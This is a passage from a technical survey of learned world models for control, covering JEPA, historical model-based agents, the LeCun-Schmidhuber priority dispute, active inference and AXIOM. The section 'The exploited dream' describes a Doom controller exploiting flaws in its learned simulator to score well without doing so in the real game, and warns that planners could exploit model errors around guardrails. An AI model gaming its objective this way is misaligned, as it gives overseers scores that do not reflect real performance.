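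Their best version used a distance that can differ by direction, as between the top and bottom of a hill. It succeeded 96% of the time on the large-step wall task and 63% of the time in the mazes, compared with 89% and 54% for the JEPA with variance and covariance terms. The maze difference is about seven successes in 80 attempts, so it could be due to chance. With ordinary distance, the value function did worse than that JEPA in the mazes, at 49%. Adding the variance and covariance terms to the value function reduced success on the large-step wall task from 94% to 75%. These terms spread representations in every direction, which may conflict with making distance measure the number of steps.

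LeCun's advice allows RL to train the critic only to correct it after a plan fails. Here RL shaped the representation from the start, before any planning. *PAN* also gives reward a permanent role, using prediction error to train the world model and reward to train the part of the agent that chooses actions.

### What LeCun's own circle does

LeCun and his collaborators most closely follow his advice to abandon generative and contrastive methods. I-JEPA, V-JEPA and LeJEPA all learn without reconstructing their input or using mismatched pairs. The group also favours model-predictive control, though it now borrows value functions from RL to improve planning.

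The group's record on probabilistic models is mixed. LeJEPA pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution, but it doesn't try to calculate the probability of an image. The energy-based alternative, with a latent variable for each unknown, is still largely missing from the group's planners. Huang describes all the JEPA world models built before 2026 as deterministic. In his 2023 slides, LeCun listed learning and planning in non-deterministic environments among the unsolved problems.

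LeCun's public advice had changed by September 2026. Leiphone reported from ECCV that he told researchers to stop struggling with generative models, stop working on language models, and turn to joint embedding, abstract representations and world models. He no longer included reinforcement learning among the approaches to abandon.

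## Earlier agents with learned world models, 1990 to 2018

Learned world models for control are more than thirty years old. Most earlier agents used them mainly to train a controller, or policy, which then acted without planning. Designers trained the controller either by passing gradients through the model or by using experience simulated by the model. LeCun's planner would instead run its model before every deliberate action.

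### Backing up a truck

Nguyen and Widrow (1990), in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, trained a network to reverse a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained another network, the emulator, which is a world model in LeCun's terms. From trips with random steering, it learned to predict the angles of the cab and trailer, and the position of the trailer's rear, after each short movement.

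The controller then steered the truck backwards until it hit something. Nguyen and Widrow could measure the error only at that point, from the trailer's final position and angle. They treated the truck as a black box with no known derivatives, so they sent the error back through the emulator, step by step, to find out how each steering signal had contributed to it. They then adjusted the controller's weights.

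Suppose the truck starts 1 metre to one side of the dock, and at each of two steps the controller reduces the remaining distance by a fraction w. With w = 0.2, the truck ends 0.64 metres away, for a squared error of 0.41. The derivative of this error with respect to w is −2.05, so subtracting 0.1 times the derivative raises w to about 0.40. On the next attempt, the truck ends 0.35 metres away. LeCun's gradient planner does a similar calculation to improve the actions in a single plan. Here the calculation improves the controller itself, so the truck would also end closer to the dock than before if it started 2 metres away.

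The real controller needed 16 lessons of increasing difficulty and about 20,000 attempts. By the end, the typical error was about 3% of a truck length sideways and about 7 degrees in the trailer's angle. The controller also worked from starting positions not used in training. When Nguyen and Widrow added a penalty for steering, the truck made fewer sharp turns but parked a little less accurately. Designers could already shape behaviour in 1990 with weighted terms in the training objective, but they had to retrain the controller after changing them.

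Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart gave a general account of this approach in *Forward Models* (1992). They asked how a system can learn which commands to send when a teacher can specify only the desired result, such as where a hand should end up. One option is to record random movements and train a network to map hand positions directly to joint angles. This can fail when several sets of angles put the hand in the same position.

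For example, suppose a flat arm has two links, each 1 metre long. The hand reaches (1, 1) with the shoulder at 0 degrees and the elbow at 90, or with the shoulder at 90 and the elbow at −90. A network trained on both solutions with squared error predicts their average, 45 and 0, which straightens the arm and puts the hand at (1.41, 1.41). A forward model instead predicts positions from angles, and each pair of angles gives only one position. Gradients through the forward model then lead the controller to one of the two solutions.

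The forward model can be inexact if the controller's error is measured from the real hand's final position, because the model then only has to give the direction in which to change the command. Suppose the model predicts that one more degree at the shoulder will move the hand 2 centimetres, when it will really move 1. The corrections will be the wrong size, but they will stop only when the real hand reaches the target.

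### Recurrent networks with pain and pleasure

The truck's controller received the truck's full state at every step. A robot often has to act with less information. For example, a single camera image doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, which he presented at the NIPS conference in 1990. He used two recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input, so they can remember what came before.

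The controller receives ordinary inputs, such as vision, and special inputs for pain and pleasure. Each special input has a desired value that never changes. The model network predicts all of these inputs from the controller's actions. In slightly simplified notation, the two networks minimise

Model: Σ (y[t] − y_pred[t])²

Controller: Σ (c − r[t])²

where y is an input, y_pred is the model's prediction of it, r is a pain or pleasure input and c is its desired value. As with the truck, the controller's gradients come through the model.

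The model has to predict what the robot will see as well as the pain it will feel. If a robot turns left, sees a wall a second later and then drives into it, the turn affects the pain through what the robot saw and did in between. A gradient can pass back through those steps to the turn only if the model also predicts the view of the wall.

Schmidhuber described several ways this can go wrong when both networks learn at once. The model may forget one part of the environment while the controller is exploring another. The controller may also repeat one action indefinitely, so the model never learns what other actions would do. He proposed adding adjustable randomness to the actions and rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the model predicted badly. He called the second remedy adaptive curiosity.

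He also added a critic that predicts future pain. Its target is the next pain signal plus γ times its own next prediction, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a pain of 1 that is three steps away gives a prediction of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. LeCun's critic has the same purpose.

The experiments were small. In one, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without being told how fast either was moving. Attempts initially lasted about 25 steps on average, and within a few hundred trials some lasted more than 1,000. But the pole never stayed up indefinitely, and the best results came from using handwritten equations in place of the learned model. The critic did better on an easier version in which the speeds were given. It predicted four kinds of pain separately, two for hitting the ends of the track and two for dropping the pole. In all five runs, the controller kept the pole up for more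 than 30,000 steps after at most 750 failures. An earlier system needed over 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps.

### Dyna: practising in a learned maze

At the same conference, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented an approach called Dyna that needs no gradients through the model. A Dyna agent takes a step in the real world, records what happened in its model, and then takes k imaginary steps in the model. It learns from real and imaginary steps with the same rule. One version uses

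Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [r + γ e(y) − Q(x, a)]

where Q(x, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state x, r is the reward, y is the next state, e(y) is the value of the best action there, and β is the learning rate.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first success sets the value of the last step to 1 and leaves the others at 0. Without a model, the agent must walk the corridor again to raise the value of the second-to-last step to 0.9. A model lets it repeat the walk in simulation instead and set the earlier values to 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

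Sutton tested this in a maze of 54 squares, some of them blocked. The agent usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip when it took 100 imaginary steps for every real one, but needed many more trips without imaginary steps.

He then changed the maze. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 steps, while a third earned almost no further reward. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, the only version that found it was the one that gave a bonus to actions the agent hadn't tried for a long time. An agent that plans to use a blocked path soon runs into the barrier and corrects its model, but an agent that doesn't know about a shortcut has no reason to look for it. Both corrections require the agent to keep acting in the real world.

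### "World Models"

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied these ideas to video games, with raw images as input. Their agent has three parts.

- The image compressor is a variational autoencoder. It turns each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a vector z, with 32 numbers for the car-racing game and 64 for Doom, and learns by reconstructing the frame from z.
- The predictor is a recurrent network. It uses the current z, the action and its own memory h to predict the next z. Its output is a mixture of five bell curves for each number, so it can represent several possible futures.
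- The controller computes a = W[z, h] + b, which is just a weighted sum of its inputs. For car racing, z has 32 numbers, h has 256 and there are three actions (steering, accelerating and braking), so the controller has 288 × 3 + 3 = 867 parameters. The compressor has over 4 million.

The team trained the first two parts on 10,000 episodes of random play, without rewards. They then evolved the controller. In each generation, they tried 64 sets of weights, scored each by its average reward over 16 attempts, and used the best to choose the next 64. This method needs only the total score and works well for up to a few thousand parameters.

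In the car-racing game, the car had to cover as much of a randomly generated track as possible in little time. A controller given only z averaged 632 points, wobbling and missing sharp corners. Adding a layer of 40 units raised the average to 788. Giving the original controller both z and h raised it to 906, with a standard deviation of 21 over 100 attempts. The game counts as solved above 900, and the best score reported earlier was 838. The predictor uses h to forecast the next frame, so the controller could react to what was coming without simulating it.

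The result shows that predictive features help, but it doesn't show that a world model reduces the amount of practice needed. The controller evolved in the game itself and took 1,800 generations to reach an average score of 900. With 64 × 16 attempts per generation, that is about 1.8 million drives.

The Doom experiment is a better test of learning in a model. The player had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room, and the score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained the predictor to forecast whether the player would die. The predictor could then replace the game, so they evolved the controller inside this "dream" of predicted vectors. In the real game, the controller survived an average of 1,092 steps. Random play lasted 210 steps, the best result on the public leaderboard was 820, and the game counted as solved at 750. They used the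 real game only to record random play and to test the controller.

### The exploited dream

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move in the dream that sometimes kept the monsters from firing. At other times, its movements made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick worked in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

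Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. A controller that searches for high scores can end up in situations unlike the recorded play, where the predictor is often wrong. The controller also received the predictor's memory as input, which is like letting a player read the internal state of the game engine. The experiment also differed from the truck because Nguyen and Widrow used their model to work out how to reduce an error measured outside it, while the dream supplied the score as well. A controller could therefore keep any points it gained by exploiting a flaw in the dream.

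To remedy this, they made the dream more random. The temperature, τ, controls how the predictor chooses among possible futures. At τ = 1 the predictor uses its own probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely outcome, and a higher one gives the others more weight. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. The method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1.15 the chance of firing becomes about 13%, while at τ = 0.1 it falls to less than one in a billion. Raising the temperature also widens each bell curve.

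| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the dream and slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn and needed no trick to score well. Tricks that depend on precise movements matter more at moderate temperatures, where extra randomness makes them unreliable. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from, which is probably why the score fell again at 1.30.

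The remedy has limits. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best temperature, and Ha and Schmidhuber didn't report how much the averages would change if they retrained the controllers. The dream score also didn't show which temperature was best, since it was highest where the real score was lowest. Finding the best temperature therefore required testing the controllers in the real game.

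For harder games, they proposed repeating the process, so that an improved controller could record new experience for the predictor. This would help correct the predictor's errors, as real steps do in Dyna. A planner that searches a model for low-cost actions can also exploit the model's errors, as Li and colleagues suspected in their tests of gradient search. This becomes a safety problem if the cost includes guardrails.

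### How LeCun's design differs

"World Models" (2018) and LeCun's design both predict representations, but they learn those representations differently. In "World Models", the compressor learns by reconstructing pixels before the predictor is trained, so the predictor's targets are fixed and collapse isn't a danger. But the compressor is trained without any information about which details matter for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber found that it reproduced the brick patterns on the walls in Doom but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in car racing, which supports LeCun's complaint about reconstruction. They suggested training the compressor together with a model that predicts reward, but noted that the compressor might then be hard to reuse for other tasks.

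The predictor itself is a probabilistic model, the kind LeCun tells researchers to abandon. Its mixture of bell curves serves much the same purpose as the latent variable in his fork-in-the-road example, since one curve can represent a monster that fires and another a monster that waits. The mixture also provides the probabilities that a planner needs.

The designs also differ in where their goals come from. In Schmidhuber's 1990 system, pain is an input and the model has to learn what causes it, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost is built into the agent. In "World Models", the goal affects only the training of the controller. Someone who wanted the Doom player to stay near the left wall would have to evolve a new controller, though they could do this in the same simulated environment. In LeCun's design, they would add a cost term and have the agent plan again.

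The drawback of this flexibility is that LeCun's agent has to search for a plan as it acts. The truck controller and the Doom player choose each action in a single pass, as LeCun's agent does in Mode-1. Later generative agents such as Dreamer 4 also train a policy inside a learned model.

Researchers had proposed planning through a learned network decades before 2022. Schmidhuber wrote in 1990 that his two networks could also be used to look ahead, and referred readers to a technical report he had written that year. Other researchers at the same conference presented a planner that worked in essentially the same way as LeCun's Mode-2. It linked copies of a model network in a chain, improved a sequence of actions by gradient descent, carried out the first action and then planned again.

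*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) proposed a third way to use a model. The controller learns to send queries to the model and use whatever is helpful in the answers. It might learn to plan in large steps, or to ignore the model when its predictions are bad. LeCun specifies the planning procedure in advance, which makes it easier to see where the objective enters. Schmidhuber's controller is less constrained, but its designers would find it harder to work out what it was using the model for.

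### The priority dispute

Within weeks of the publication of LeCun's position paper, Schmidhuber posted comments on OpenReview, where LeCun had published it, and wrote a blog post that was 6,300 words long, according to Analytics India Magazine. He wrote that the paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990–2015". According to the magazine, he had interrupted a session by Ian Goodfellow at NIPS in 2016 to claim that he had done work similar to GANs earlier, and most researchers had sided with Goodfellow.

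The charge of repetition is largely correct. LeCun had already granted that almost all of his ideas were old, and his paper "does not claim priority" for them. It lists four main contributions:

- an overall architecture in which every module is differentiable and many are trainable;
- JEPA and its hierarchical version, as world models that don't generate their input;
- a way to train representations that are both informative and predictable, without contrastive examples;
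- a way to use hierarchical JEPA for planning under uncertainty.

The complaint about citations is harder to dismiss. The introduction cites only a 2021 work on the comeback of differentiable world models when it says that RL researchers had long neglected them. That passage does not mention that Schmidhuber had trained a controller through such a model in 1990. In the interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun pointed out that he did cite one of Schmidhuber's papers. He called his own paper a working document and said he had posted it partly to collect more references.

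LeCun has also argued that ideas are easy to come by and that credit belongs to those who show how to make them work. By that standard, "World Models" has its own strong claim to credit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the first paper to make this kind of dreaming work at scale from pixels, and says its addition to the 1990 design was a set of newer tools.

In March 2026, Schmidhuber extended the dispute to JEPA itself, arguing that it is "essentially identical" to predictability maximization (PMAX), a family of methods he and Daniel Prelinger described in 1992. In PMAX, two networks receive related inputs, and each learns an output that is predictable from the other's. A further term keeps the outputs informative, so the networks can't succeed by always giving the same answer. In a reply that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially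 the 1992 PMAX*, LeCun joked that he had written f(x) = 0 in high school and, since every theory is a special case of that equation, had invented everything.

The joke doesn't address the comparison. Like VICReg, PMAX makes two representations agree and uses extra terms to prevent collapse, which weakens any claim that the second and third contributions are new. But "essentially identical" overstates the similarity, because PMAX doesn't predict the effects of actions or plan with several levels of abstraction.

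Hierarchical planning is the most distinctive of the four contributions, although in 1990 Schmidhuber had already reported first steps towards networks that generate subgoals. LeCun's paper contained no experiments, and Zhang and colleagues demonstrated planning with a hierarchy of JEPAs only in 2026. If credit depends on making an idea work, LeCun's claim to hierarchical planning rests mainly on their results.

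## Active inference and free-energy agents

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed another account of agents that plan with a learned world model. His free-energy principle describes any system that persists, from a cell to a person, as if it were minimising its surprise at what it observes. Active inference applies the principle to agents. An active-inference agent has no separate reward, because its goals are part of its probabilistic model of the world.

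### Surprise and variational free energy

In active inference, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent's model gives it. Surprise is 0 for a certainty and about 4.6 for something with a 1% chance. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists three ways to reduce it. The agent can change its beliefs to fit the observation (perception), change the parameters of its model (learning), or change the world so that it observes something else (action).

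To calculate p(o) exactly, the agent would have to add up every hidden state of the world that could have produced o, which is usually impossible. It therefore minimises a number that is never smaller than the surprise, the variational free energy. If x is the hidden state and q(x) is the agent's belief about it, then

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = complexity − accuracy

where E_q is an average over the belief. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from what the agent thought beforehand. Accuracy is the average of ln p(o | x), and it is high when the belief explains the observation well.

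Suppose a robot has two chargers, a good one that works on 80% of attempts and a bad one that works on 20%. It doesn't know which is which, so it starts with even odds. It tries the left charger, which fails.

| Belief that the right charger is the good one | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

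A belief that ignores the failure explains it badly, and one that jumps to certainty moves too far. The best belief is 80%, which matches Bayes' rule. Its free energy equals the surprise, −ln 0.5, because the robot had given failure a 50% chance. Prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is unclear, which was Friston's (2010) answer, in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, to a critic who asked how such an agent would cope with ambiguous observations.

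### Checking a cue before acting

Changing its beliefs can't bring the robot's free energy below the surprise of what has already happened. To do better next time, it has to choose actions that lead to better observations. It can't know those observations in advance, so it averages over the ones it predicts. The result is the expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for one step of a plan π as

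G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

In the first term, the distribution p̃(o) gives high probability to the observations the agent wants, so unwanted outcomes raise G. The second term is the expected information gain. KL measures how much the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation differ from its beliefs before it. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G. It can also choose at random, with better plans more likely, as *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes.

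Now suppose the robot is in a hall between the two chargers. Each is again equally likely to be the good one, and a sign on the wall shows which it is. The robot's preferences are 0.7 for charging, 0.2 for standing idle and 0.1 for a failed attempt, which give costs of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. It has no preference about what the sign says.

| First action | Expected cost of outcomes | Information gained | G |
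|---|---|---|---|
| Try either charger | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| Read the sign | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The robot reads the sign first because this identifies the good charger, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, while trying a charger once gives only weak evidence. If it considered outcomes alone, it would try a charger instead. If the sign reads "left", the robot has nothing more to learn about the chargers, so G depends only on the expected outcomes. G is 0.75 for the left charger, 1.91 for the right one and 1.61 for reading the sign again, so the robot goes left.

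An ordinary planner with no information term can also account for the value of the sign if it looks far enough ahead and lets later actions depend on what it observes. Over three steps, the expected cost is 3.10 if the robot reads the sign and then uses the indicated charger twice, and 3.29 if it tries chargers from the start and learns from the results. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't represent the plan "read the sign, then go where it points". The information term partly makes up for this by giving value to reading the sign in itself.

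### Preferences as prior beliefs

The preferences p̃ have the mathematical form of a belief about what the agent will observe. In *JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like test for active-inference agents, the preference is a bell curve over a signal that registers collisions. The curve is centred on the target value, 1, and a smaller width σ makes the preference stronger. As with JEPA's prediction error, −ln of the bell curve is a squared error divided by 2σ², apart from a constant. If the signal is 0, this cost is 0.5 when σ is 1 and 50 when σ is 0.1. A preference is therefore a weighted cost, and a designer can usually turn a cost C into a preference by making p̃(o) proportional to e^(−C).

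In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) liken precise preferences to LeCun's intrinsic costs. They say preferences define "the kind of thing I am". Some preferences are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as preferring coffee to tea in the morning. They treat a form of reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent has one precise preference, for an outcome called reward, and hardly cares about anything else.

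LeCun's design doesn't let learning change the intrinsic cost, but active inference has no such rule. The 2013 paper *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says that the relevant prior beliefs may come from natural selection or from experience. A robot that learned its preferences from whatever usually happened to it might come to prefer a flat battery if its chargers were unreliable. Its designers would have to decide which beliefs learning can't change.

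Treating goals as beliefs can also lead to wishful thinking, since a robot that "expects" to be charging might conclude that it is. Millidge and colleagues therefore recommend two models, an accurate one for prediction and a temporary copy biased towards the agent's goals. This brings active inference closer to LeCun's design, which separates the world model from the cost module.

### The dark-room objection

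If agents minimise surprise, they might be expected to find a dark, silent room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that this option has little appeal, so perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the organism's model. The 2013 paper says that organisms' prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, determine what surprises them. Most would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a 2018 paper, adds that a bat might be an exception.

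For example, after a minute in the room a person predicts darkness with near certainty, so nothing there is surprising in the everyday sense. But if p̃(darkness) is 0.01, each step in the dark adds a penalty of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. The room also soon stops providing information, which is another reason to leave.

The reply meets the objection by counting anything the agent doesn't want as surprising. But without knowing an agent's preferences, nobody can use the principle to predict whether it will leave the room. An engineer who builds such an agent still has to specify its goals, as LeCun's designers would.

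### Does curiosity follow from the principle?

Supporters of active inference say that curiosity follows naturally from minimising free energy, whereas RL researchers often add a bonus for exploration by hand. Millidge and colleagues tested this claim by working out what variational free energy would be if one simply moved it into the future. They called the result the free energy of the future (FEF) and compared it with the expected free energy (EFE):

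FEF = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

EFE = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The free energy of the future (FEF) uses the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, while the expected free energy (EFE) uses its belief before the observation. EFE therefore equals FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in EFE "by construction" and doesn't follow from the free-energy principle.

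With the robot's preferences, FEF is just the expected cost of the outcomes. This is 1.33 for trying a charger and 1.61 for reading the sign, so the robot doesn't read the sign. Millidge and colleagues say that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible, because they write the preferences as a biased link between hidden states and observations, which makes information gain appear as a penalty. So FEF either penalises information gain or ignores it, depending on how the designer expresses the preferences, and gives no bonus for it in either case.

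Millidge and colleagues proposed a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the gap between the agent's predicted and preferred futures. It keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so an agent can use one objective for perceiving and planning. They suggest it as a simple replacement for EFE. But it also favours actions with uncertain results. Trying a charger gets an extra 0.50 for the uncertainty about whether it will work, while reading the sign gets nothing. The scores become 0.64 and 0.92, so the robot again ignores the sign.

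In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) recovered planning based on expected free energy (EFE) from variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors", prior beliefs that favour informative actions. In their experiments, these priors produced information-seeking behaviour, and policies that could respond to events did better than fixed plans when actions had random effects. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) proved that restoring the term missing from EFE doesn't help on its own, because another term cancels it, and obtained EFE by adding constraints instead.

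These results show that variational inference can include curiosity, but not that it must, since in both cases the researchers had to add something to get it. Millidge and colleagues' main point therefore still holds, though it doesn't make the information term less useful.

### Friston's proposal for general intelligence

"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" presents active inference as a route to general AI. Friston and colleagues argue that a thing can persist in a changing environment only if it can predict and control what crosses its boundary, which requires at least an implicit model of its surroundings. They define intelligence as gathering evidence for such a model. They treat learning as slow inference and choosing between model structures as slow learning, so a single objective covers everything from recognising an object to redesigning the model.

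Friston and colleagues expect the most capable systems to be networks of people and machines. In their example, someone locked in a dark room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and works out that the room holds an elephant. Six people who tell each other what they feel can reach the answer much faster, but only if they share the concepts of a tail and a trunk. They therefore want AI systems to exchange beliefs, with measures of confidence, through a common language and addressing system.

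In December 2022, "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" gave a timetable for three stages of AI. "Sophisticated" intelligence, in which agents plan around what they will come to know, would take one year. The paper said this stage corresponds to what people usually call artificial general intelligence. Systems that could take their users' perspective would take two years, and a collective superintelligence would take eight.

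The argument is too general to support such dates. Friston and colleagues apply it to everything "from rocks to rockstars", and they acknowledge that it doesn't determine how a particular system should maximise the evidence for its model. Progress was also slower than they expected. *AXIOM* (2025) reported that active inference had typically been applied to small tasks with carefully designed priors. Many of the researchers who wrote it worked for VERSES, the company that funded the proposal.

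### AXIOM

The AXIOM agent learns to play simple video games from pixels without neural networks or gradients. Each of its four parts is a mixture model, in which each data point is assumed to come from one of several simple components.

- The first part groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
- The second assigns each object to a type, so that what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to others.
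- The third stores simple patterns of motion, such as "ball in free flight".
- The fourth predicts which pattern comes next, and what reward, from the object's surroundings and the player's action.

AXIOM updates its beliefs after every frame and adds a component when no existing one explains what it observes. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar components in the fourth part, which helps it generalise. For example, after losing points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can infer that it will lose points wherever the ball hits the bottom.

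The researchers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they had created with help from a language model. They compared it with BBF, a model-free RL agent, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, and its last column shows AXIOM without the information term.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information term |
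|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three agents in six games and tied for best in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although according to the paper's text it matched or beat both other agents in every game. It led by a very large margin in Gold and Hunt, but its lead over DreamerV3 in Impact was small compared with the variation between runs. VERSES summarised the results as a normalised score of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3.

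AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. Planning added another 252 to 534 milliseconds, less than DreamerV3's 823.

This is good evidence that knowledge about objects makes learning faster. The researchers built that knowledge into AXIOM and designed the games around a few single-coloured objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide, which suits AXIOM's assumptions. They say they haven't tested it on complicated control tasks, and that more complex games such as Minecraft would require a way to learn the built-in assumptions from data.

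The results give less support to active inference itself. AXIOM's preferred outcome was the game's own score, so its goal was an ordinary external reward. Removing the information term raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The researchers explain that the term drew AXIOM towards states that were informative but lost points. A longer test might have given it time to benefit from what it learned. Turning off the merging of components made a much bigger difference, lowering the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

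### After AXIOM

VERSES said that Gameworld 10k had "direct, strong relevance" to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by acting. But on June 18, 2026, after reviewing its business and market opportunities, VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to stop its AI research and development. The decision was commercial and is weak evidence about whether the theory is right, but it removed the programme's main industrial backer.

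*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a different kind of system, a language-model agent that writes its world model as a computer program. One function reduces the screen to the few variables that matter, and another predicts how an action will change them. The agent revises the program whenever a prediction fails, and searches for a plan once it judges the program reliable. With the language model GPT-5.6-sol, it achieved a strong result on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 85.1% for less than $20 per game. Its world model is explicit and easy to read, as supporters of active inference recommend, but the agent builds it with a language model rather than by minimising free energy.

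Active-inference research continued elsewhere, mostly on a small scale. In October 2026, *JAXbounce* still presented a Pong-like game as a step beyond the simple environments used in earlier tests.

### Where it parts from LeCun

Friston wants an agent's beliefs to be probabilities, while LeCun prefers energies. Friston and colleagues also think that when LeCun argues against generative models, he considers only how accurately a model predicts its data. Variational free energy also has a complexity term, which should discourage a model from storing useless detail. If a video flickers at random, a model that records the flicker has to revise its beliefs at every frame, which adds complexity. Treating the flicker as noise can therefore be just as good as recording it.

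This is a reasonable answer in principle, but a complexity term doesn't separate the details that matter for a task from those that don't. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their image compressor with such a term, and it still missed important road tiles.

The two programmes also differ over structure. LeCun wants the encoder to learn to identify objects, whereas AXIOM's designers built objects into the model. Friston and colleagues favour discrete hidden states that correspond to recognisable things and properties.

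The two programmes differ less in training. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* argues that a JEPA with the SIGReg term implicitly minimises a form of variational free energy, which would explain why the design works. This result applies to learning and doesn't give the JEPA preferences or curiosity. Huang similarly says that the variational JEPA tracks beliefs about hidden states but isn't a full active-inference agent.

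Friston and colleagues say explicit models would make AI more transparent. People could query a system's beliefs and its confidence in them, trace how it reached a conclusion, and look for bias. AXIOM supports this on a small scale, since its researchers could plot where on the screen it predicted gaining or losing points. Larger models might be much harder to interpret. Friston and colleagues also warn that biased data would still produce biased systems, and that technical measures alone can't solve the problem.

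They also hope agents that share parts of a model with their users will understand people well enough to cooperate with them. But an agent that understands what someone wants won't necessarily pursue it. Whether it does depends on its preferences, which the designers still have to choose.

The information term makes control harder, because a unit of information always offsets a unit of expected cost. Suppose the robot's preferences are 0.2 for standing idle and 0.01 for burning its arm. The cost of a burn is then ln 20, or 3.0, higher than the cost of standing idle. If the robot could learn which of 30 equally likely explanations was correct by touching a hot plate, it would gain ln 30, or 3.4, so it would touch the plate. Lowering the preference for burns makes this less likely. Setting it to zero makes the cost infinite, so the robot could no longer compare two plans that each carried a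 tiny risk of a burn. In LeCun's design, curiosity is a cost term that the designers could give a small weight or leave out.

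## System 2 deep learning and the consciousness prior

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, agrees with Friston that a machine's beliefs should be probabilities. He began from the view that neural networks had become good at fast, intuitive judgement, which Kahneman calls System 1, but still lacked System 2, the slow reasoning people use to recombine what they know when they face something new. In the slides for his guest talk *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Bengio labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "DL 2.0".

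In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) give the example of someone driving home from work, who can chat with a passenger until a roadblock appears and then has to concentrate. People can also apply a new traffic rule after hearing it once, though slowly and awkwardly at first, whereas a network typically needs a lot of practice.

### A few variables at a time

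A prior here is an assumption that designers build into a learning system. In *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017), the assumption is that a few well-chosen variables are enough to make a useful statement about the world. Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean what a person is aware of at a given moment and can report, not subjective experience.

The design has two main steps:

h[t] = F(x[t], h[t−1])

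c[t] = C(h[t], c[t−1], z[t])

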